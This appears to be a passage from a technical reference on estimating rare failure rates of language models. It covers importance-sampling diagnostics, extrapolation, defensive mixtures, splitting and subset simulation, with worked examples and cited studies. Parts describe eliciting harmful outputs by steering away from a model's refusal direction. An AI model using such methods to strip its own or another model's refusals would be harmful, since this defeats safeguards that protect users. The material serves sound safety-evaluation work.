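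Twisted SMC's error grew from 7.5% to 61%, and LMTailRisk's from 3.2% to 58%. The Weighted Ensemble versions had errors of 1% to 14% for the widest definition. Weighted Ensemble has an advantage here because it generates all its text with the target model, so none of its output is tied to the old definition. The reference values come from about 46 failures found by direct sampling at the strict threshold and 303 at the loose one. These counts make the small errors hard to compare, but errors of around 60% are much too large to be sampling noise.

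Moving from the strict to the wide definition of failure adds about $2.5\times10^{-4}$ to the failure probability, but the twisted SMC estimates rose by only 27% of that amount and the LMTailRisk estimates by 31%. The estimates rose too little because the proposals concentrated on very toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that count as failures only under the wide definition.

Effective sample size can improve while this happens. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sampled responses are hits, each with weight 0.005, so the estimate is $1\times10^{-4}$ and the event ESS is 20. The evaluator then loosens the definition of a hit, and 20 more responses with the same weight qualify. The event ESS and the estimate both double, to 40 and $2\times10^{-4}$. If the true probability under the new definition is $6\times10^{-4}$, the estimate is now a third of the true value, but its relative error bar is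 smaller than before.

Using the same harmfulness judge, Angell and colleagues count scores of at least 0.75 as failures, while Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 for most requests and at 0.7 or 0.85 for two others. A proposal tuned for one threshold needs to be checked again before it is used for another.

### Extrapolation as a rival estimate

Responses from a model that fails more often can also be used without importance sampling. In a 2026 LessWrong post, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate the failure rate at several strengths of amplification, fit a straight line to its logarithm and extend the line to the target. This method has no importance weights, so none of the three diagnostics applies. Its accuracy depends on the logarithm of the failure rate staying linear as far as the target.

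Reichherzer and colleagues began with a four-point line of the same kind. It used 4,096 responses, about 87 times fewer than their direct counts, and came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both the original and the fine-tuned model. They put part of that success down to luck. Their own method replaces the four points with a single batch of responses at one strength. Let $\alpha_*$ be that strength, $\hat P_*$ the failure rate observed there and β the setting that corresponds to the target. The estimate is

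$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha_*)\,\hat s}$$

The slope $\hat s$ of the log failure rate is the average, over the sampled failures, of the rate at which the log-probability of each exact response changes with α. These rates are calculated from the model's token probabilities.

The same batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, which is closely related to the extrapolated one. If the log-probability of each response changed linearly with α, $e^{(\beta-\alpha_*)\hat s}$ would be the *geometric* mean of the hits' weights, whereas importance sampling uses their ordinary mean. A heavy weight has much less influence on a geometric mean, so extrapolation is more stable.

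In the running example from the first section, the ordinary mean gives an estimate of $1.0\times10^{-4}$, which drops to $4.0\times10^{-5}$ without the heaviest hit. The geometric mean gives $3.9\times10^{-5}$, which drops only to $3.1\times10^{-5}$. The geometric mean is more stable, but it is biased low because it is always below the ordinary mean when weights are unequal. In the actual method, the log-probabilities also curve downwards, so the linear rule overestimates the weights. This pushes the estimate up, so extrapolation can err in either direction.

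Reichherzer and colleagues compared both estimates with direct counts for 41 targets. They also included importance sampling from a proposal chosen with a labelled pilot sample. Each final batch had 1,024 responses. In the table, the typical error is the median factor by which an estimate differs from the count, the bias is the geometric mean of the estimate divided by the count, and the spread is the factor by which those ratios vary. A perfect method would have a value of 1 on all three.

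| Targets | Method | Typical error | Bias | Spread | Labelled responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 short expressions | Extrapolation | 1.36 | 0.91 | 1.78 | 14,300 |
| | Importance sampling, same batch | 1.35 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 14,300 |
| | Importance sampling, pilot-chosen proposal | 1.19 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 56,100 |
| 12 longer functions | Extrapolation | 1.39 | 1.21 | 2.36 | 7,200 |
| | Importance sampling, same batch | 1.30 | 0.78 | 6.25 | 7,200 |
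| | Importance sampling, pilot-chosen proposal | 1.42 | 0.52 | 4.10 | 20,700 |

For short expressions, a failure takes essentially one form, and importance sampling works well. The version with a pilot is the most accurate of the three. It needs about four times as many labels as the extrapolation method but only slightly more computation (56,100 responses versus 50,200), because the extrapolation method also generates unlabelled responses to decide where to measure.

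For the longer functions, typical errors stay small but the spread of the importance-sampling estimates grows sharply. A median does not show this spread, because most of the twelve estimates are accurate and a few are very inaccurate.

Coverage separates the accurate estimates from the inaccurate ones. Reichherzer and colleagues define it as the share of directly sampled failures whose program also occurs among the proposal's failures. For the seven targets with coverage of 90% or more, importance sampling from the same batch gave between 0.80 and 1.37 times the direct count. For the five with lower coverage, it gave between 0.013 and 11 times the count. Extrapolation was closest to the count for all five, though it was still about eight times too low for one. With high coverage, importance sampling was closer than extrapolation, which overestimated every time, once by a factor of five.

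Of the 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three. These results have a limit similar to that of the earlier comparisons, because every target had at least five directly counted failures and none had a probability below a few in 100,000. The 41 targets also exclude one pair of models on which the method abstained.

### Would the diagnostics have caught the misses?

Reichherzer and colleagues report no effective sample size, largest-weight share or k-hat in their main comparison. For the longer functions, though, readers can roughly estimate the event ESS from the bootstrap intervals, because an estimate that depends on one or two weights varies widely when the responses are resampled.

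Four of the same-batch estimates were off by more than a factor of four, and two of those were too high. One was the elevenfold overestimate described earlier, which a single rare failure dominated. The other was 4.6 times the direct count. The interval for that ratio ran from 0.79 to 13, which also suggests a low event ESS and a large share for the heaviest hit. An evaluator who computed either diagnostic would probably have seen a warning in both cases.

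The two underestimates look different. They were for the encryption task from the previous section, where the estimate was 77 times too low, and a file-loading task, where it was about 24 times too low. The event weights must have been fairly even in both cases, because the small direct counts, 21 and 8 failures, explain nearly the whole width of both intervals. For the encryption task, the event ESS was probably around 100 or more, which corresponds to an error bar of 10% or less.

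Comparing the two estimators exposes the encryption error but would have helped less with the file-loading task. There, the extrapolated estimate was only about three times the importance-sampling estimate, and the direct count was eight times the extrapolated estimate.

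## Which thresholds are defensible, and what follows when they are missed?

A threshold for a weight diagnostic is defensible if passing it keeps the error within a limit the evaluator chose. The two best-known thresholds for effective sample size, N/2 and 400, were chosen for other purposes.

### Where N/2 and 400 come from

In a particle filter, resampling drops low-weight particles and copies high-weight ones. This keeps the weight from concentrating on a few particles, but the random choice of survivors adds variance. A common compromise, according to *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), is to resample only when the ESS falls below N/2. *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) adds that this avoids needless resampling while the weights are still fairly even. The N/2 threshold is therefore a rule for when to resample, and has no direct link to the accuracy of the final estimate.

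Even for resampling, N/2 is a convention. *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* (2022) treats the fraction of N as a design parameter between 0 and 1. *Parameter Estimation, Model Reduction and Quantum Filtering* (2009) suggests two-thirds as a rule of thumb, though its author knew of no threshold that is best in general.

The running example has a full-sample ESS of 562 out of 1,000, so it passes a threshold of N/2 but fails one of two-thirds of N. Its relative standard error is 61%. The nearly ideal proposal from the section on effective sample size has a full-sample ESS of 10 and fails both thresholds, although its relative standard error is only 0.3%. Applying N/2 to the event ESS doesn't work either, because the event ESS cannot exceed the number of hits, so a proposal with a 2% hit rate could never pass.

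The ESS threshold of 400 comes from Markov chain practice, where it is a common minimum for four chains (100 per chain), meant to keep standard errors and convergence checks stable. This kind of ESS corrects for correlation between successive samples, not for unequal weights. It can also be high when the average is meaningless. In Stan's guide, 4,000 draws from a distribution with no mean had an ESS of 3,976 by the usual formula.

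### Thresholds based on a tolerable error

For rare events, the relative-error identity gives a threshold. To keep the relative standard error at or below r, the event ESS must be at least about 1/r². The last column below applies this to two models that each have the stated event ESS, and gives the smallest ratio of their estimated failure rates that is two standard errors from equality. It uses a normal approximation for the logarithm of the ratio, which is crude in the first two rows.

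| Event ESS | Relative standard error | Smallest detectable ratio between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 4.1 |
| 11 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 25 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 400 | 5% | 1.15 |

An evaluator who only needs the order of magnitude of the failure rate might accept an event ESS of 11. Someone checking whether a new version of a model fails a third more often than the old one needs about 100 for each version. If there is no particular decision to make, 25 is a reasonable default.

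Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a threshold of about this size in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They begin with 200 direct samples and stop there if at least 20 are failures. With exactly 20 failures, they calculate a relative standard error of about 21%. Under direct sampling the event ESS equals the number of failures, so their rule amounts to requiring an event ESS of at least 20.

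The standard error also has to be reliable, and it depends on the squared event weights. Applying the ESS formula to those squares and requiring a result of at least 10 keeps the uncertainty in the standard error to roughly 16%. In the running example, the result is 1.1.

A largest share of 5% among the hits guarantees an event ESS of at least 20, and so a relative standard error of at most 22%. The converse doesn't hold, since an event ESS of 25 is possible with a largest share of almost 20%. The share limit is stricter, but it also keeps a single hit misclassified by the judge from changing the estimate by more than 5%.

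### Why the usual intervals fail

Thresholds matter partly because the usual confidence intervals are least reliable when a few weights dominate. The normal interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, assumes that the estimate varies symmetrically from run to run. It is also too narrow in runs that miss the failures with the largest weights, where the estimate is low.

In the earlier variation on the running example, a hit of weight 0.060 appears on average once in 1,000 responses. The nominal 95% interval then contains μ in only about 65% of runs, and nearly every interval that misses μ is too low.

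Bootstrapping doesn't solve this, because it redraws responses from the sample and cannot produce a weight that the sample lacks. In the running example, the middle 95% of bootstrap estimates run from about $2\times10^{-5}$ to $2.4\times10^{-4}$. The upper end is too low, since the rough calculation in the section on the largest share reached $3.7\times10^{-4}$. This happens because the bootstrap treats the sample's one heavy hit per 1,000 responses as the true rate. If a run has no hits, both methods give a zero-width interval at zero.

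Normal intervals can work well when no small group of weights dominates. Kim and colleagues used them when relative standard errors were mostly a few percent or less. A relative standard error of 1% corresponds to an event ESS of 10,000, so their conditions were very different from those in the running example.

Underestimating a failure rate is usually the more serious error in safety evaluation, because a developer may then release a model that fails more often than anyone expects, whereas an overestimate may lead to unnecessary testing or a delayed release. Angell and colleagues warn that testing only a few responses per prompt can create "a false sense of security", and a collapsed importance-sampling estimate can do the same even with thousands of responses. A low estimate that misses its diagnostic threshold should therefore not count as evidence of safety.

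### Cut-offs and what they leave open

The table uses a tolerable error of 20%. Cut-offs marked "Derived here" follow from the calculations in this reference and have not been tested in published work.

| Diagnostic | Computed on | Cut-off | Source | What passing does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event ESS | Event weights | At least 25 | Derived here | That the sample contains every important kind of failure |
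| ESS of the squares | Squared event weights | At least 10 | Derived here | That the error bar allows for weights not yet seen |
| Largest share | Weights of hits | At most 5% | Derived here | That no heavier hit exists |
| Expected largest share | Weights of hits, averaged over repeated samples | At most 1% | Chatterjee and Diaconis, as an example | How large the error is |
| k-hat | Weights of the h hits | Below $\min(1-1/\log_{10}h,\ 0.7)$ | Vehtari and colleagues; using h as the sample size is derived here | That the tail continues smoothly past the heaviest hit |
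| Full-sample ESS | All importance weights | At least 250, for the self-normalised estimator only | Derived here | That the weights of the failures are even |
| Average weight | All importance weights | Within two standard errors of 1 | Derived here | That the proposal covers the rare failures |
| Spread between five runs | Estimates from independent runs | At most 1.5 times the reported standard error | Derived here | That the runs did not all miss the same failures |

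The full-sample cut-off of 250 keeps the self-normalised estimator's total error to about 21% when the event ESS is 25. The last cut-off is set at 1.5 times the reported error because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the estimates are normally distributed and the reported error is correct, the observed spread still exceeds this cut-off about 6% of the time.

A short report can cover the essentials in six items. For the running example they are:

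- **Hits:** 20 among 1,000 responses.
- **Event ESS:** 2.65, which means a relative standard error of 61%.
- **Largest share over hits:** 60%.
- **k-hat:** not available, because 20 hits give four tail points and the software needs five.
- **Repeated runs:** none.
- **Outside checks:** none. There is no second proposal, and nobody has scored failures from another source under the proposal.

The example fails because its event ESS is below 4, which misses even the threshold for a 50% error, and its largest-weight share is twelve times the limit. If the judge was right about the hits, the evaluator can still say that the target can fail. The figure of $1.0\times10^{-4}$ is a reason to investigate further, but the evaluator should not report it as a measured failure rate.

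### More samples

If the weights seen so far are representative, the event ESS grows in proportion to the number of responses. The running example would need about 9,400 responses to reach an event ESS of 25, which corresponds to 20% error, and about 38,000 to reach 100. Direct sampling would need about 250,000 responses for 20% error. These projections are rough because one hit largely determines the current event ESS of 2.65, so it is better to recompute the event ESS after each new batch.

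K-hat gives some indication of whether more sampling is worthwhile. According to *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)*, a larger sample may help if k-hat is above the limit for the sample size but below 0.7. Between 0.7 and 1 the bias is large, and the only possible benefit of more samples listed on the page is a less variable and possibly lower k-hat.

Forecasts of the required sample size are unstable, because a small change in k-hat can change them greatly. For one heavy-tailed distribution in Stan's guide, the first 400 draws gave a k-hat of 0.64 and a required sample size of about 560. With all 4,000 draws, k-hat rose only to 0.69, but the required sample size tripled to about 1,700.

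Sampling more responses does not help in practice if the proposal almost never produces an important kind of failure, such as way B in the two-way example, or if the judge or the token probabilities are wrong.

### A proposal closer to the target

When there are many hits but their weights are very uneven, the proposal usually needs to resemble the target more closely. With steering, this often means steering less strongly. Angell and colleagues find a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal and subtract the activations' component along it. Subtracting the whole component makes harmful answers more common but can also change the model's wording, which makes the weights more uneven, so they often subtract only a fraction.

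For every target model, the proposal chosen by the tuning procedure gave 500-response estimates with lower error than proposals steered at other strengths. The procedure can also adjust how much of the target to mix into the proposal and when to stop steering.

### Mixing in the target

A *defensive mixture* draws some whole responses from the target itself. Before each response, the evaluator chooses the target with probability a and the proposal otherwise. The weight of every response, whichever model generated it, is then

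$$w_{\text{mix}}(x)=\frac{p(x)}{(1-a)\,q(x)+a\,p(x)}\le\frac1a$$

The bound holds because the denominator is never less than a·p(x). With a share of 0.1, no weight can exceed 10, but light weights rise by up to 11%, a factor of 1/(1 − a), because the proposal generates fewer of the responses.

The mixture limits the worst weights, but the limit is very high for a rare event. In the running example, a share of a = 0.1 changes the heaviest hit's weight only from 0.060 to 0.066, because it was already far below the limit of 10. In the two-way example, the weight of a B hit falls from 80 to 9.0, and B becomes about nine times as common. The true relative standard error for N = 1,000 responses falls from about 2,500% to 850%, still worse than the 320% of direct sampling. The mixture guarantees an error no larger than direct sampling would have with a·N responses, here 100.

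Kim and colleagues drew whole inputs for mathematics problems from defensive mixtures in which the target distribution had a share of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. On one problem template, where the learned proposal was very good, a share of 0.1 reduced the number of inferences needed for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 156-fold relative to direct sampling, but a share of 0.5 reduced it only 83-fold. On another template, raising the share from 0.1 to 0.5 improved the reduction from 5.3-fold to 8.6-fold. So a larger target share reduces efficiency most when the proposal is already good.

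Angell and colleagues mix the models at every *token* instead. The next-token probability is a times the target's plus 1 − a times the steered model's. Each token ratio is then at most 1/a, but a response of T tokens multiplies T of these ratios, so the bound on its weight is only $a^{-T}$. For a share of 0.5 and 100 tokens, that is about $10^{30}$. (They claim only that the divergence from the target is finite, which is true but leaves room for enormous weights.)

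Suppose the target gives each of a response's 100 tokens 10% more probability than the steered model does. The response then has a weight of about 13,800. Sampling whole responses from a mixture of the two, with a share of 0.1 for the target, reduces the weight to just under 10. Mixing their probabilities at each token with the same share reduces it only to about 5,100.

Mixing tokens is still useful because it works like weaker steering. For small differences, it multiplies each token's log-ratio by about 1 − a. Setting a = 0.5 therefore cuts the variance of the log-weight to roughly a quarter, though failures usually become less common too. An evaluator can combine the methods by drawing most responses from the token-level mixture and the rest from the target.

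### Switching to the target after a few tokens

Another option is to steer only the first t tokens and sample the rest from the target model. Every token ratio after the switch is exactly 1, so the weight depends only on the first t tokens. If the token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, a fully steered response of 1,000 tokens has a log-weight variance of 10, but switching after 50 tokens reduces this to 0.5. Under the log-normal approximation, the effective sample size rises from 0.000045 to 0.61 of the number of samples.

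Switching to the target model after the opening works best when the opening largely decides whether the response will be a failure, as when a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. It works poorly when the target often goes back to refusing after the switch, or when the failure depends on a later choice, such as a destructive command near the end of a long answer. In these cases the full-sample ESS can improve greatly while the number of hits falls sharply, so the evaluator should choose the switching point by its effect on the event weights.

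### Cross-entropy tuning

The cross-entropy method chooses among proposals by how much probability they give to known failures. Angell and colleagues first generate pilot responses, each with randomly chosen settings for steering strength, switching point and mixing share. They then select the settings φ that minimise

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,h(x_i)\log q_\phi(x_i)$$

Here n is the number of pilot responses, h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight that corrects for sampling from the pilot distribution instead of the target. A proposal scores well if it gives high probability to the pilot's failures, especially the heavily weighted ones. Trying new settings requires rescoring the pilot responses but not generating more.

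Weights can collapse in the pilot too. If the 20 hits in the running example were the pilot, the heaviest one would supply 60% of the total weight in this formula, and the method would mostly tune the proposal to reproduce that response. The pilot therefore needs its own event ESS and largest-weight share. If the pilot contains no B failures, tuning on it also does nothing to steer the proposal toward B.

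Another problem is that the formula minimises the divergence from the ideal proposal, not the variance of the estimate. In the section on long texts, that criterion favoured the lopsided proposal, even though its relative standard error with 1,000 responses is 56%, compared with 22% for the even one. It is worth comparing the event ESS of the few best candidates on fresh responses before choosing.

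Kim and colleagues tune the proposal ten times, each time sampling from the latest version and shifting it towards the failures found. Each step keeps 90% of the old distribution for every variable in the problem, such as a name or a number. After ten steps, this limits the weight to about 2.9 per variable, or 194 for a template with five variables, and the defensive mixture lowers the limit to 10 or less. If an iteration finds no failures, the proposal does not change, so the method works only if failures are common enough to find at the start. It also gains little when failures are spread widely. On one template where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 2.6% of the time, the savings were at most 1.2-fold.

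### Truncating or smoothing the weights

Truncation replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. One common cap is √N times the average weight, which is about 0.0032 for the event weights of the running example. Applying it lowers the five heaviest hits and has these effects:

| | Raw event weights | Truncated event weights |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of μ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | $3.4\times10^{-5}$ |
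| Event ESS | 2.65 | 16 |
| Relative standard error | 61% | 25% |

Truncation cuts the estimate to a third of its previous value, and it shrinks the error bar because it discards the evidence of a heavy tail. Pareto smoothing is less drastic but can have the same drawback. According to the PSIS documentation, the ESS reported by the loo package is too optimistic when k-hat is over the limit. Evaluators should compute all the diagnostics on the raw weights and report the raw estimate alongside any adjusted one.

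Truncation has one good use in safety work. If the cap is fixed in advance, the truncated estimate is too low on average, so the evaluator can use it to support a claim that the failure probability is at least a certain size, but not a claim that it is small.

### Splitting

Splitting methods avoid likelihood ratios by generating everything with the target model. Liu and colleagues use Weighted Ensemble, which works like this:

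1. Start N responses, each with weight 1/N.
2. Extend them all by some number of tokens, then group them by how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Within each group, draw a new set of partial responses from the old ones. A promising group with few members gets more copies, and a crowded group gets fewer.
4. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.
5. Repeat until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that are failures.

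The estimate is unbiased no matter how the method forms the groups, because step 4 preserves each group's total weight. The grouping affects only the variance. Scores for partial responses can be uninformative early on, so Liu and colleagues' best versions group first by the model's internal activations and later by the judge's score.

Event ESS is misleading here because copies share their openings. Suppose 10 of 1,000 openings look promising, and the method expands them into 500 copies with a total weight of 0.01. If 50 of the copies end in failure, the estimate is 0.001 and the event ESS is 50, which suggests a relative error of about 14%. But the total weight is itself an estimate based on only 10 openings, so it alone has a relative error of about 31%.

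A rough remedy is to add up the weights of all hits that descend from the same early opening and apply the ESS formula to these totals. With 10 openings, the result cannot exceed 10. It is still only a warning sign, because resampling makes the totals depend on one another. Repeating the whole procedure independently is the better check.

Liu and colleagues prove that their estimates become normally distributed as N grows, but this doesn't guarantee that the estimates are close to normal at the sample sizes they used. A probability estimate cannot be negative, so estimates with a spread of 155%, the lowest in their toxic-story test, cannot be close to normal.

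### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. Eshra and colleagues use it to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive responses. They convert random vectors into 40-token prompts for the model being tested. At each level they keep the 100 most extreme cases out of 1,000, then use a Markov chain to generate 900 more that are at least as extreme as the least extreme case kept.

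For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the longest tenth of responses began at 1,425 tokens. Among the cases generated above that length, 18.2% reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of reaching that target is 0.1 × 0.182 = 0.0182. The method needs only prompts and responses, so it can be used on models whose token probabilities are not public. Eshra and colleagues also applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

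Estimating a probability of $10^{-4}$ takes four such levels and 3,700 responses. If the samples were independent, each level would contribute a relative error of 9.5%, and the four together about 19%. Direct sampling with 3,700 responses would have a relative error of about 164%. But the Markov chain's samples are correlated, so the real error is larger than 19%, by an amount that depends on how quickly the chain moves between different kinds of prompt.

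Tied scores cause another error, which Eshra and colleagues acknowledge but do not correct. Suppose a judge scores responses in steps of 0.25, and 25% of them score at least 0.25 but only 5% score 0.5 or more. No cut-off separates exactly the top tenth. If the method sets the cut-off at 0.25 but still multiplies by 0.1, the estimate is 2.5 times too low. Multiplying by the actual fraction at or above each cut-off avoids this, but the evaluator then has to record how many cases are tied.

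Eshra and colleagues checked four configurations by running the method five times on each and comparing the results with direct sampling. Every five-run average fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered. Changing the model that generates the prompts altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Even an accurate estimate is therefore a failure rate for artificial prompts, not for the prompts that users send.
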